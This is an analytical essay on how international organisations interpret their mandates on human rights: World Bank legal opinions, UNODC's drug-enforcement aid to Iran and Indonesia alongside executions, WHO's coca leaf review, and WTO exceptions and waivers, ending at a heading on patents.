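Courts rarely rule on even a clear breach by an international organisation. Only states can be parties to contested cases before the International Court of Justice, so nobody can sue an organisation there, and an organisation can at most ask for an advisory opinion. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints only against states that joined its convention. National courts usually have to dismiss cases against an organisation because it has immunity from suit. An organisation's own lawyers and governing body therefore mostly decide what the law requires of it.

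### The World Bank's ban on political activity

The World Bank is an example of an organisation that interprets its own legal limits. Article IV, Section 10 of its founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, forbids the Bank and its officers to "interfere in the political affairs of any member" or to let a borrower's political character influence their decisions. "Only economic considerations shall be relevant to their decisions", and they must weigh these impartially.

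The clause does not mention human rights, so how it applies to them depends on what counts as political or economic. The Bank's Executive Directors, who represent its member states, decide this by simple majority, and a member can appeal to the Board of Governors. In practice, the directors have mostly relied on opinions from the general counsel, the Bank's senior lawyer. *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2015) traces how those opinions changed. Alston was then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, an independent expert who reports to UN bodies.

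In the mid-1960s the UN General Assembly asked the World Bank to deny assistance to South Africa and Portugal because of apartheid and colonial rule. The Bank refused in 1967, on legal advice that complying would be a political act. In 1995 its general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, argued that the Bank's lending already promoted economic, social and cultural rights, but that its Articles of Agreement normally barred it from promoting political rights. He allowed a possible exception for pervasive violations with significant economic effects.

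Roberto Dañino went further in an opinion he circulated in January 2006, on his last day as general counsel. He wrote that the Bank could consider any kind of human right that was economically relevant, and should do so where violations had an economic impact. He added that it could also help countries meet their human rights obligations. *World Bank, When Will It Be Human Rights First*, by ESCR-Net, a network that campaigns for economic and social rights, calls this the most progressive internal interpretation so far.

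Dañino's opinion didn't last long. In October 2006 his successor, Ana Palacio, described it as permitting but not requiring action on human rights, and gave an assurance that human rights would not lead to more loan conditions. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank on human rights* (2006) objected that she ignored the Bank's own contribution to violations. In 2013 another general counsel, Anne-Marie Leroy, pointed out that the Board had never seen or endorsed Dañino's opinion, so nobody should present it as Bank policy. She was right about the procedure, and the Board could have settled the question by voting on it.

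Alston's main legal criticism is that the Bank applies a double standard, and his best evidence is an opinion that Leroy wrote in 2012 to justify work on criminal justice. She defined development broadly and showed that crime slows growth and hurts the poor. She read the ban on political activity as covering only partisan politics and ideological disputes, and proposed ways to manage the risk of breaching it. Alston argues that each step of this reasoning would equally justify work on human rights.

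The Bank's changing approach to corruption supports Alston. Human Rights Watch (2013) quotes James Wolfensohn, a former Bank president, recalling that its general counsel had warned him in great secrecy not to mention the "C" word. The Bank later took up corruption openly under the same Articles. In *The World Bank*, a shorter article, Alston adds that the drafters wrote the clause before any international catalogue of human rights existed. This argument applies the Commission's point about evolving concepts to the word "political".

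Alston concluded that for most purposes the World Bank was a "human rights-free zone". He had examined 13 Bank projects from 2012 to 2015 on gender-based violence, and none of their documents dealt substantively with it as a human rights issue. But he did not want the Bank to punish governments. In 2014 it delayed a $90 million health loan to Uganda over a law against homosexuality, while other countries that criminalised homosexuality kept their loans. Alston thought this was arbitrary and likely to frighten borrowers. He proposed a due diligence policy that would set out when the Bank must stop supporting a project.

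Besides citing its Articles, the Bank makes practical arguments. Officials told Alston either that a human rights policy would have unmanageable consequences or that it would change little because the Bank's schools, clinics and water projects already advance human rights. He observed that these replies contradict each other. Officials also cited competition from lenders without meaningful safeguards, according to UN News' *World Bank safeguards ‘go out of their way’* (2014), and Alston answered that copying those lenders risked a race to the bottom. The competition argument deserves some weight, since a rule protects nobody if the borrower takes the same project to another bank. But it has no bearing on what "political" means in the Articles, because it concerns a policy's results.

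Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank safeguards review* (2016) found that campaigners, UN experts and some member states were still asking the Bank to include human rights in its new safeguard rules. The Environmental and Social Framework, which the Board approved later that year, partly met this request. It opens with a vision statement that refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and promises to help members with their human rights commitments in a manner consistent with the Bank's Articles of Agreement, but the statement does not impose requirements on borrowers.

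The political ban in Article IV, Section 10 remains in force. In 2023 the Bank halted new public lending to Uganda over another law against homosexuality, saying the law contradicted the Bank's values. In 2025 it announced that it would resume lending with extra protections. The ban evidently leaves room for such decisions, but the Bank still has no general rule about when human rights require them.

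### Ranking without a judge

A legal ranking can still help people who want to comply. An official who refuses to fund a police unit that tortures does not have to show that the refusal serves the agency's main objective, because no objective can justify torture. Governments can make similar legal arguments. When Canada legalised cannabis, Russia initially threatened to challenge it before the International Court of Justice. Eliason and Howse think states have considerable room to act if they present such a policy as a way of balancing drug control and human rights duties. If the drug control bodies rejected the balance, they would be judging human rights law, which is not their field.

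A ranking of legal norms cannot make a reluctant organisation apply it. The World Bank's lawyers shifted back and forth in their conclusions while the treaty text stayed the same. The ban on apartheid is on the Commission's list of peremptory norms, but even a court would have had to decide whether that ban also forbids lending to a government that practises apartheid. In 1967 no court was available to rule on the question, and the Bank decided it for itself.

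The Commission deliberately did not address which institution should decide, saying that institutions could best deal with that question themselves. This is the hard part of drafting a new mandate, because a clause that puts human rights first needs an interpreter who does not depend on the governments that pay for the organisation's other work.

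## Drug control: treaty bodies, enforcement aid and the coca decision

Four international bodies share the work of drug control, and none of them is responsible for resolving conflicts between drug treaties and human rights. Three treaties define their work. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 restricts opium, coca, cannabis and drugs made from them to medical and scientific use. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 extends controls to amphetamines, LSD and other mostly synthetic drugs. The trafficking convention of 1988 obliges states to criminalize a long list of activities, from production to money laundering, and to help each other prosecute them. None of the three requires the death penalty, but they allow states to adopt stricter measures.

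The three treaties explicitly mention human rights only once, in Article 14(2) of the 1988 convention, the savings clause on illicit crops from the poppy example. The clause also requires governments to take account of traditional licit uses where there is historical evidence of them, but it does not cover arrests, trials or sentences. UNODC's 2012 position paper overstated the treaties' commitment when it claimed that the agency's mandates under the drug conventions "all reaffirm the importance of full respect for human rights".

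### Who does what

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs is the political body, whose 53 member states set policy, vote on which substances the treaties control and oversee UNODC's drug programme. The International Narcotics Control Board has 13 members, who serve as individual experts. They monitor whether states comply with the treaties and whether countries get the controlled drugs they need for medicine. UNODC provides the secretariat for both bodies and also trains police, buys equipment and supports treatment centres. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses substances and recommends how strictly states should control them.

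Defenders of this system see drug control as compatible with human rights. In their view, a customs officer who intercepts heroin is protecting the people who would have taken it. The treaties' preambles state a concern for the "health and welfare of mankind". Even the International Drug Policy Consortium (IDPC), a network of groups that want reform, accepts in *Strengthening the role of the World Health Organization in global drug policy* (2019) that this concern was the primary reason for creating the system. The Convention on the Rights of the Child also obliges states to protect children from illicit drugs and from being used by traffickers.

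That is a good argument for having drug control, but it has little bearing on how a state should treat the courier. It also resembles what World Bank officials told Alston about their schools and clinics. An organisation that believes its ordinary work serves human rights has less reason to check whether some of that work harms them.

### How rights entered the drug bodies

The drug bodies took up human rights late and separately. In 2008 the Commission adopted resolution 51/12, which reaffirmed that states should counter the drug problem with full respect for human rights. The resolution asked UNODC, the Commission's secretariat, to work closely with the UN's human rights agencies, but it placed no new duty on member states.

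The Board took longer to address human rights. For years it declined to discuss them because its mandate was the drug treaties, and it regarded the choice of punishment as a matter for each state. In March 2014 it changed its position on one point and encouraged states that had the death penalty for drug offences to consider abolishing it. Nobody had amended the treaties in the meantime, so the Board's earlier silence had been a choice about how to read its mandate, much like the changing opinions of the World Bank's general counsels.

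In 2018 the heads of the UN agencies agreed on a common position on drugs. It endorses decriminalisation, cooperation with civil society and harm reduction, which means services such as clean needles and methadone that make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop. The position guides UN staff but does not bind states, and its influence is hard to find even at UNODC, which leads the UN's work on drugs. *Aiding Executions* (Provost, Snip and Bychawski, 2026), a study for the campaign group Harm Reduction International and the Institute for Journalism and Social Change, reports that UNODC's strategy for 2021 to 2025 seems not to mention it.

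### What UNODC told its own staff

UNODC had already decided how its staff should deal with partners that violate human rights. Its 2011 guidance note and 2012 position paper contain the same passage about countries that execute people for drug offences. If executions continue after requests for guarantees and high-level political intervention, UNODC "may have no choice but to employ a temporary freeze or withdrawal of support".

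The position paper sets out six escalating responses. Staff can begin with complementary activities, such as supporting public defenders alongside the prosecutors UNODC already helps. They can add safeguards that monitor for a particular event, such as a treatment centre admitting people against their will, or ask the government for a formal undertaking. The next step is political intervention, such as a letter to the minister of justice. A freeze needs senior management's approval and is possible only if other measures have failed. Withdrawal is the last resort, and it need only affect the activities that assist the violation, so a methadone programme could continue after police training stopped.

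Each step is sensible, but the guidance sets no deadline for moving from one to the next. A country office could hold talks with a ministry for ten years while delivering equipment to its police and still be following the guidance. UNODC acknowledged that clear rules and "bright lines" were elusive, and warned that financial pressure to work with a particular state institution could be intense.

The UN's Human Rights Due Diligence Policy, the 2011 rule on support for non-UN security forces, is stricter on paper. A UN agency must suspend or withdraw its support if there are substantial grounds for believing that the force receiving it continues to commit grave violations. Under the policy's guidance, quoted by Provost and colleagues, this applies even if the support did not cause the violations.

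The policy does not fit drug enforcement well because it covers security forces and the authorities that command them, whereas courts impose death sentences. UNODC could argue that a border force that arrests a courier has not itself violated anyone's rights. But UNODC weakens that argument in its own position paper by accepting that even training border guards may be linked closely enough to later executions to make it responsible under international law.

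### Aid to Iran from 1999 to 2015

UNODC opened an office in Tehran in July 1999. According to its official history of the office, *Islamic Republic of Iran*, UNODC supplied drug-testing kits, sniffer dogs and vehicles to carry them, body scanners for several airports, and specialised training between 2005 and 2010. Of the 12 donors the history names for those years, 11 were European governments or the European Commission, and the other was Japan.

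The office also gave legal advice. According to Provost and colleagues, a 2008 evaluation noted that UNODC had helped update the drug categories that would determine penalties in a draft law. The amended law of 2011 extended the death penalty to new categories, including methamphetamine. They write that this "appears to relate" to UNODC's advice. Their evidence is that the advice and the amendment both concerned drug categories, which does not establish that UNODC proposed or expected the penalties. But a year after the amendment, UNODC's position paper gave helping a state draft a law that violates human rights as an example of how aid could go badly wrong.

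The programmes measured police work by counting seizures and arrests. A programme from 2011 listed an increased number of seizures among its outcomes, and Iranian authorities credited UNODC's support, including 28 dogs, with the seizure of more than 42 tons of narcotics. UNODC's annual report for 2018 still cited the arrest of 236,000 drug offenders and traffickers. The multitask model predicts that an agency will favour visible results like these. In Iran, an arrest that UNODC counted as a success could also lead to an execution.

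Denmark stopped funding the Iranian projects in 2013, and its development minister called the withdrawal a signal that executions were unacceptable. The United Kingdom and Ireland also withdrew. A 2014 United Nations report put executions in Iran in 2013 at about 700, more than 70 per cent of them for drug offences.

Provost and colleagues report that in 2014 independent evaluators commissioned by UNODC called human rights the most critical issue for the organisation. They wanted the Tehran office to contact the UN human rights office urgently and to develop a programme on criminal justice for drug offenders. Paul Janssen, who led the evaluation, said in an interview for the study that the head of UNODC's country mission had "almost explicitly" forbidden him to raise the subject, and that UNODC told the evaluators their conclusions were wrong. This is one man's account, given years later,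 but he was in a good position to know. In its response, recorded in an annex to the evaluation, the Iranian government dismissed the subject of human rights as questionable.

IDPC's *UN to fund Iran anti-drugs programme despite executions of offenders* (March 2015) reported that UNODC had agreed to new funding for anti-trafficking programmes in Iran. The campaign group Reprieve estimated at the time that Iran was hanging at least two people a day for drug offences. This was close to the situation the 2011 guidance describes, in which executions continue despite repeated appeals, but UNODC continued its support.

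No published decision shows that UNODC's senior management considered a freeze and rejected it. Such a decision would be an override. Without one, the evidence fits sidelining better, because the guidance remained in force while the office focused on seizures, its budget and the next programme.

### The law of 2017 and what came after

In 2017 Iran changed its drug law again. Until then, possession of 30 grams of heroin, cocaine or methamphetamine had carried a mandatory death sentence. The new law raised the threshold substantially and allowed courts to review earlier death sentences. Executions for drug offences fell sharply over the next few years, but were rising again by 2021 and then passed their earlier level.

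| Year | Executions for drug offences in Iran | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | More than 400 | Provost and colleagues |
| 2013 | More than 70% of about 700 executions | United Nations |
| 2014 | More than half of at least 753 executions | IDPC |
| 2020 | About 25 | Calculated from the 2025 figure and the increase given by Provost and colleagues |
| 2024 | At least 503 | Provost and colleagues |
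| 2025 | At least 955 | Provost and colleagues |

These counts come from different monitors and Iran keeps most executions secret, so small differences between years mean little. In 2024 the authorities announced only 15 of the 503 executions that the group Iran Human Rights counted. The fall to about 25 and the later rise to 955 are far too large for gaps in counting to explain.

UNODC and Iran signed their current programme in March 2023, when executions had been rising for some time. It runs to the end of 2026 and has a planned budget of $22 million, almost $9 million more than its predecessor. UNODC's programme document assigns $6 million each to border management and trafficking, to crime and criminal justice, and to drug prevention, treatment and HIV care. The remaining $4 million is for livelihoods outside the drug trade. UNODC hopes to raise this money from donors, but the previous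 programme had what its evaluators called drastic funding shortages.

The equal split between border work and treatment would be a real change if it were funded. In the programme that began in 2015, UNODC spent three times as much on reducing drug supply as on harm reduction. Researchers still credit its health work with helping to set up Iran's first methadone centres. This is one reason not to treat complete withdrawal from the country as the only alternative to the present programme.

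The main text of the programme document does not mention the death penalty. Its indicators for the work that UNODC delivers include the number of people trained, the supply and use of equipment, and how often Iranian officials attend international forums. The document also summarises past evaluations, including the evaluation of 2011–2014, which had called human rights the most critical issue. The summary of that evaluation reports that the overall objective "has been achieved" and that there were many achievements at the level of activities. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a programme can deliver what it promised and also carry a serious human rights risk, but someone who read only the 2023 document would miss the finding about human rights.

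### What caused the executions to fall and rise

After donors withdrew, Iran changed its law and executions fell, which campaigners can cite in their favor. Provost and colleagues describe the reform as following sustained advocacy that had led donors to leave. But they also mention growing pressure inside Iran, and the order of events does not show how much each contributed. Any effect of the withdrawals was not immediate, since Iran hanged hundreds of drug offenders in the year after Denmark left.

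Impact Iran (2019), a coalition of human rights groups, found that Iran had formally rejected the recommendation on this subject in the UN's regular review of its human rights record, yet went on to pass the law. The rejection is compatible with two explanations. Foreign criticism may have mattered little, with Iran acting for its own reasons. Or the government may have preferred to refuse the demand in public and meet part of it later, when nobody could say that it had given in.

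UNODC's aid is even harder to blame for the increase since 2021. The border programme's planned $6 million comes to $1.5 million a year, which could not plausibly account for a rise from 25 executions to 955. UNODC was also working in Iran throughout the years when executions fell. Its equipment probably contributed to some arrests that ended in death sentences, because it is meant to detect drugs, but Provost and her colleagues do not trace a particular scanner or dog to a particular execution. A responsible donor would still want to know how likely its aid was to contribute to an execution before sending more.

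UNODC and its supporters justify staying in Iran by saying that an agency on the ground can press for reform. After more than two decades in Tehran, UNODC could not prevent the return of mass executions. No evidence rules out the possibility that it made them less frequent than they would otherwise have been, but an agency that justifies its presence by its influence should be able to point to cases where it used that influence.

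### The money behind enforcement in other countries

The June 2026 study extends well beyond Iran. Provost and colleagues relied mainly on the aid database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to which donor governments report their spending. They selected projects from 2015 to 2024 that donors had labelled "narcotics control" in countries whose law allowed the death penalty for drug offences. These projects totalled $59.1 million in 14 countries, at 2024 prices. The United States paid $35.3 million, Japan $18.6 million and South Korea $4.3 million.

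Pakistan received the most, $24.2 million, followed by Iran with $10 million and Myanmar with $8.7 million. Nearly all of Iran's money came from Japan, and $8.3 million of it arrived in 2022, mostly for cargo inspection equipment at the port of Chabahar. Japan executes people only for crimes involving murder, so its aid in Iran helped enforce a drug law harsher than its own.

The total probably understates enforcement aid. Donors reported more than $330 million of narcotics control spending under "developing countries unspecified", and some of it may have gone to the same 14 countries. They also file anti-drug projects under other headings. Canada, for example, is paying UNODC about $4 million to help Iraq's interior ministry and anti-narcotics directorate, but recorded the project as public sector administration. Current spending is hard to follow because UNODC does not publish its projects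 through the International Aid Transparency Initiative, the register where many donors publish theirs.

The link to executions is also weaker than the total suggests. "Narcotics control" includes drug education and help for farmers who switch to other crops, so some of the money did not go to the police. Pakistan, which received about 41 per cent of the total, does not belong in the same category as Iran because it abolished the death penalty for drug offences in 2023. However, some of the aid came before that, and Pakistani courts still passed three death sentences for drug offences in 2024.

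The study is also inconsistent about UNODC's share. According to the key findings, about two-thirds of the money went through multilateral organisations, "in particular" UNODC, but the conclusion attributes the whole two-thirds to UNODC. The key findings' wording is safer, because some of Japan's aid for Iran went through UNOPS, the UN's procurement and project agency. The study's figure of $85 million for UNODC's own spending on enforcement support since 2010 comes from different data and includes regional programmes, so adding it to the other total would be misleading.

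The study's key findings mention independent evaluations and then state that UNODC treated abuses by its partners as only a "reputational risk", so readers could mistake the phrase for an evaluator's. UNODC's planners wrote it in the agency's country programme for Indonesia starting in 2017, in a risk table where they rated both the likelihood and the impact of such abuses as low. This makes it stronger evidence about the agency's attitude than an evaluator's criticism would be.

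Evaluators of the Indonesian work, quoted by Provost and colleagues, found in 2020 that the programme had "not sufficiently emphasized" human rights. The 2025 evaluation of the regional programme found uneven progress and noted that staff often saw human rights due diligence as a "procedural formality".

A drug seizure in Indonesia was also an awkward example of how UNODC measures success. In May 2025 the authorities seized almost two tonnes of methamphetamine from a ship called the Sea Dragon, and the head of UNODC's Indonesian office publicly congratulated the national drug agency. The statement did not mention what might happen to the crew. The following February prosecutors sought the death penalty for all six crew members. One of them, 24-year-old Fandi Ramadhan, had just joined the ship and said he had not known about the drugs. The court sentenced him to five years in prison and two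 others to life. UNODC had trained Indonesian maritime officers to board and search ships, though the study does not establish that those officers took part in this raid.

### UNODC's reply

UNODC answered the study in writing before it was published. In UNODC's *Response to requests for comments* (2026), a spokesperson restated that the death penalty for drug offences is incompatible with international standards and referred to the Secretary-General's call for a moratorium on executions. The spokesperson also said that UNODC works with every member state because traffickers cross borders and excluding a country could create gaps that increase the risks for everyone. Retaining the death penalty can obstruct extradition, which gives UNODC a practical argument against it when talking to interior ministries.

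This is a reasonable case for keeping an office in Tehran and involving Iran in regional cooperation, but a weaker one for giving detection equipment to the police there. A country can take part in meetings, exchange forensic knowledge and receive help with HIV treatment without receiving dogs and scanners, and UNODC's own position paper allows that separation.

According to the reply, UNODC also follows the Human Rights Due Diligence Policy and builds risk assessment into all aspects of its programmes. Evaluators in 2025 described a less thorough practice. Outsiders could check which account is right if UNODC published its assessments for Iran and Indonesia, as the study recommends. Publishing them would cost little money, but governments might cooperate less with an agency that made public its doubts about their police.

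UNODC pointed out that contributions without earmarks make up less than one per cent of its income. Donors choose which activities to fund, and many choose efforts to reduce drug supply. UNODC says it is always trying to raise more for prevention and treatment. It expects its total budget to shrink from $923 million to $783 million for 2026–2027, while its earmarked drug programmes grow from $225 million to $235 million.

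Earmarking explains a good deal. A secretariat with almost no money of its own cannot pay for a human rights officer in every country office, and a manager who refuses a large grant may have to dismiss the staff whose salaries it covers. But the due diligence policy applies to support regardless of who funds it, and an earmark does not oblige UNODC to accept a grant. UNODC also solicits funding, as in its Iran programme, which promises an active search for donors, including for border management.

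Some of the people Provost and colleagues interviewed put more weight on culture. Brendan Kahn, a former member of UNODC's HIV team, said that many of its managers had come from interior ministries, justice ministries or the police and tended to see drugs as a security problem first. He said he had watched health-based recommendations disappear as they moved up the hierarchy, and that many country offices were too small to have a human rights specialist. His account is consistent with the influence of foresters in the US Forest Service, but he is one former employee, and his side lost those arguments.

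The donors also disagree among themselves. Christian Schneider, who studied UNODC in 2012, found its funding split between governments that supported more progressive drug policies and governments that opposed them, and concluded that no state really wanted a strong agency with views of its own. Provost and her colleagues found a nearly even split again in 2025. The secretariat therefore has good reason to avoid any decision that would offend half of its donors, such as freezing aid to a member state over executions.

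### The coca leaf review

UNODC's choices in Iran involved money and diplomacy. For the coca leaf, member states had given the first decision to a different kind of institution, a body of scientific experts, and human rights advocates found its result just as unsatisfactory.

People in the Andes and the Amazon have chewed coca for thousands of years. The leaf usually contains 0.2 to 0.8 per cent cocaine and has a mild effect similar to coffee's. The 1961 convention nonetheless places it in Schedule I with purified cocaine and requires states to abolish coca chewing. WHO's assessments in the 1950s helped bring this about. *The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma, 2026) describes those assessments as biased and racist. Martin Jelsma works for the Transnational Institute, which campaigns for reform of the drug treaties, and most of the detailed published criticism of WHO's coca review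 comes from him and his colleagues.

WHO had come close to correcting its position once before. A three-year research project concluded in 1995 that traditional coca use seemed to have no negative health effects and had positive social functions. According to Jelsma, WHO did not publish the study because the United States threatened to cut its funding. If so, the case resembles the list of shame, where Ban believed that threats to UN programmes had forced his decision.

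In June 2023 Bolivia formally asked WHO for a critical review, which reconsiders how strictly a substance needs to be controlled. Colombia endorsed the request a year later. WOLA's *Coca Chronicles* reports that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights also supported the review at the March 2024 session of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs. Under the treaty, WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence studies the evidence and recommends keeping the substance in its current schedule, moving it to another or removing it from the schedules. The Commission then votes on any change.

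Outside academics spent a year reviewing the literature for the committee. They found no evidence that using coca leaf causes clinically meaningful harm to public health, and no association with significant dependence. They thought its possible medical uses deserved more research. They wrote that the scientific literature was still consistent with the unpublished 1995 study.

The committee met from 20 to 22 October 2025. WHO had chosen 14 medical experts, none of whom, according to Jelsma, came from the Andean region or specialised in coca, Indigenous knowledge or human rights. On legal questions, including treaty interpretation, they could consult observers from WHO's legal office and from two bodies in the drug control system, the International Narcotics Control Board and UNODC. The observers' advice may have been sound, but a lawyer from the UN human rights office, had one been present,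 might have read the same treaties differently.

In December 2025 WHO announced that it would recommend no change. The committee recognised coca's cultural and therapeutic importance to Indigenous peoples, but one of its reasons for keeping the leaf in Schedule I was that cocaine is easy to extract from it. Under the 1961 convention, a substance qualifies for control if it is open to similar abuse and harm as the drugs already listed, or if people can convert it into one of them. On the committee's reading, the leaf can therefore belong in Schedule I even if it is harmless in itself. The committee also argued that reducing controls on the leaf "could pose an especially serious risk to public health", because it would weaken controls on cocaine production.

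Jelsma and Walsh call the interpretation of convertibility controversial in *Coca Chronicles*. Jelsma criticizes the second reason in more detail. Other articles of the 1961 convention, reinforced by the 1988 convention, restrict coca growing and the use of the leaf for illicit cocaine, and these controls would still apply if the leaf left the schedules. He adds that the cocaine market has expanded despite the leaf's more than sixty years in Schedule I, so the committee needed to explain why keeping it there would help now, and he says it did not.

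Jelsma has a point about the missing explanation. A defender of the committee could answer that legal sales of leaf would make it harder for the police to tell which shipments were going to cocaine laboratories, even with the other controls in place, and that nobody knows how large the market would be without Schedule I. But the committee needed to support that argument with evidence if it wanted to rely on it. Jelsma's objection doesn't address the convertibility argument, which may have been enough on its own.

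Before the decision, the Transnational Institute (2025) warned that WHO was reading its mandate too narrowly. It pointed out that WHO's strategy on traditional medicine includes Indigenous peoples' rights as a guiding principle, and that WHO is leading work on a global plan for Indigenous health. Other WHO departments therefore already treated these rights as part of their work. The committee's members could reasonably reply that they served as medical experts and had no special competence to rule on cultural rights.

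If they were right, somebody else should have considered those rights, and nobody did. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose member states could have weighed them, votes only on proposed changes. WHO proposed none, so the Commission had nothing to vote on at its next session, as the Transnational Institute's *WHO Critical Review of Coca Leaf* explains. The medical committee's decision to leave the leaf in Schedule I therefore settled the human rights question too. Adding an Andean specialist or a human rights lawyer to the committee might have improved its reasoning, but a recommendation against change would still have ended the matter without a vote.

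### The review panel

The Transnational Institute's *Coca review denouement* blames structural defects in both the treaties' scheduling system and WHO's procedure. An existing panel could examine such defects. The Commission provided for it in resolution 68/6, adopted in March 2025, before the coca decision. The panel's 19 independent experts are to review how the international drug control system works, with recommendations for improving it due in 2027.

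The panel can suggest that human rights specialists advise WHO's committee, that the Commission discuss recommendations against change as well as those for it, or that UNODC set a deadline after which continued executions lead to a freeze. The decisions remain with WHO, UNODC's management and the Commission's member states, some of which execute people for drug offences.

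## Trade: rights as exceptions and as conditions

When medical experts reviewed the coca leaf, no later step required anyone to weigh human rights. Trade law does have such a step, although it never mentions human rights by name. A government that breaks a trade rule can argue that it acted for another accepted purpose, and WTO adjudicators check whether the defence holds. Human rights can enter as an exception in this way. They can also enter as a condition, when a government offers low tariffs to countries that respect human rights and threatens to withdraw them. Using a condition is harder, and its success is much harder to prove, because the government is trying to change how another government treats people, whereas an exception only gives it permission to act on its own concerns.

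### How Article XX works

Three rules of the GATT, which governs trade in goods, matter most here. A member must give all other members the same terms (Article I), must treat imports no worse than similar domestic goods (Article III), and may not ban imports or limit their quantity (Article XI). An import ban imposed because of abuse in a factory will usually breach at least one of them, because a shirt made by forced labor is still similar to other shirts. The complaining country has to prove the breach, and the defending country can then try to prove that Article XX excuses it.

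A government must first show that its measure serves a purpose on the article's list. The list, as given in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, starts with public morals and the protection of human, animal or plant life or health. Human rights are not on the list, so a government would normally rely on public morals. A panel in a dispute over internet gambling defined these broadly, as a community's or nation's standards of right and wrong conduct. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, found that no government relying on public morals had ever lost at this step.

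Adjudicators next decide whether the measure is necessary. They weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. The complaining country can propose a less restrictive alternative. If that alternative would achieve the aim equally well and the defending country could reasonably adopt it, the original measure is not necessary.

The last step comes from the article's opening sentence, which lawyers call the chapeau. A government may not apply its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade. Adjudicators look at details such as who gets an exemption and whether exporters can prove their case, and a ban that passes the first two steps can still fail on these details.

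### The seal ban

The European Union banned seal products because much of its public found the hunts cruel. The ban had exceptions, including one for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities and one for hunts that manage marine resources. Canada and Norway complained. According to the WTO's summary of the dispute, *EC – Seal Products* (2021), the adjudicators found that the indigenous exception gave products from Greenland better access than Canadian and Norwegian ones, and that the marine resources exception favoured the EU's own products.

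In May 2014 the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, agreed that the ban was necessary to protect public morals but found that the EU had not justified the indigenous exception under the chapeau. ASIL's *Sealing the Deal* gives the reasons. The EU had imposed the ban because of the seals' suffering, but had done nothing to reduce it in indigenous hunts. The exception's vague wording could let in products from hunts that were really commercial. The EU could also have done more to help Canadian Inuit use the exception.

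The EU kept the ban, dropped the exception for marine management and required indigenous hunters to take account of animal welfare. Whitsitt and Bankes (2014), in the legal commentary *Sealing*, concluded that animal welfare had outweighed the interests of indigenous communities. They have a point, since the Appellate Body accepted the moral case for protecting seals and objected to the exception for indigenous hunters. But it objected partly because the exception had done too little for the Inuit of Canada.

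Other lawyers worried that almost anything could now count as public morals. Serpin's *The Public Morals Exception After the WTO Seal Products Dispute* discusses the concern that the ruling could help governments disguise protectionism. The outcome of the case partly addresses that concern. A government can easily claim a moral purpose under Article XX, but it has to apply that purpose consistently, and the EU had not.

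### A ban on goods made with forced labour

Suppose a country bans all clothes made with forced labour. *WTO Law Aspects of Import Prohibitions on Products and Services* (2022), by the ILAW Network of workers' lawyers, argues that a careful government could defend such a ban. The obvious purpose would be to protect public morals, because international law prohibits forced labour. If the workers are prisoners, the government could also use a separate item on the list, which covers products of prison labour and has no necessity test. The WTO's agreement on services has no such item.

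Whether the ban is necessary depends partly on how the government describes its aim. The ban may do little to free the workers, because the factory can sell its clothes elsewhere, but it directly helps to keep the country's own shoppers from paying for forced labour. The second aim is therefore easier to defend, and it is close to the one the EU gave for its seal ban. It is slightly perverse that the government has a stronger case when it seeks to protect its shoppers' consciences than when it seeks to free the workers.

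The exporting country might propose labels instead of a ban, but labels would leave the clothes on sale and so would not achieve the second aim. The country might also propose admitting clothes from certified factories. Canada and Norway made a similar proposal for humane seal hunts, but the Appellate Body did not consider it a reasonably available alternative, partly because hunters are hard to monitor. Inspecting a factory is easier than watching a hunt on sea ice, so certification could count as a reasonably available alternative for clothes.

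Under the chapeau, the country would need to apply the same standard to its own factories and to every exporter, and to give exporters a fair chance to show that their goods were made without forced labour. The EU's forced labour regulation of 2024, which applies from December 2027, covers goods from anywhere, including the EU itself, and requires the authorities to investigate. The American law on Xinjiang is more open to challenge because it presumes that goods from this one region involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Its defenders can answer that conditions in Xinjiang differ from those elsewhere, because workers cannot speak freely to an inspector when the state itself organises the coercion. I think the main question in any real case would be whether conditions do differ, which is a question of fact.

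The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019. After that, a government that lost before a panel could usually block the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body could not hear the case. This protects protectionist bans as much as well-designed ones.

### The waiver for conflict diamonds

Governments that don't want to depend on a later ruling can ask WTO members to suspend a rule in advance. The main human rights example concerns rough diamonds, which rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone sold in the 1990s to pay for weapons. Governments, the diamond industry and campaign groups responded with the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme that began in January 2003. Its participants should trade rough diamonds only with a certificate and only with each other.

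The second rule created a legal risk. A WTO member that stayed outside the scheme would face a total ban, even if it was at peace and could prove by other means that its diamonds had not financed a war. The participants might have won under the public morals exception, but the chapeau gave an outsider a decent argument. Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone therefore asked for a waiver in November 2002. The WTO's General Council granted it in May 2003, backdated to the start of the scheme. The waiver covered only restrictions on non-participants, because most governments thought the rules between participants were already lawful.

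Under the WTO's founding agreement, a waiver requires exceptional circumstances, an end date and a yearly review if it lasts more than a year. Members have applied the first requirement generously and have repeatedly extended this waiver. In July 2018 they extended it to the end of 2024, according to a WTO list (2020). The EU's notification of its diamond rules, *European Union #229 (v.4)* (2024) in the WTO's database, was revised in February 2025 and still cited the waiver.

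Some trade lawyers objected to the request. They thought Article XX probably already allowed the restrictions, and that asking permission implied that a measure against war crimes needed a trade body's approval. The objection is fair in principle, but the scheme could work only if nearly every trading country joined, and governments were more likely to join if nobody could sue them for it.

The waiver can protect only what the scheme covers, and the scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that rebels or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. This definition excludes violence by a government's own soldiers. In November 2024, participants lifted the embargo on the Central African Republic after 11 years. JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic* reports that the scheme then classed no diamonds anywhere as conflict diamonds, although rebels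 were still fighting in rural parts of the country.

The Northern Miner's *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamonds* describes a proposal by African producer countries to include state-sponsored violence and human rights abuses in the definition of conflict diamonds. The participants discussed a wider definition at their meeting in November 2025 but failed to reach consensus. The EU's diplomatic service expressed regret at this in *Kimberley Process* (2025). Because the scheme decides by consensus, a single determined group of participants could prevent the change, even though WTO law was no obstacle.

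### Patents and medicines
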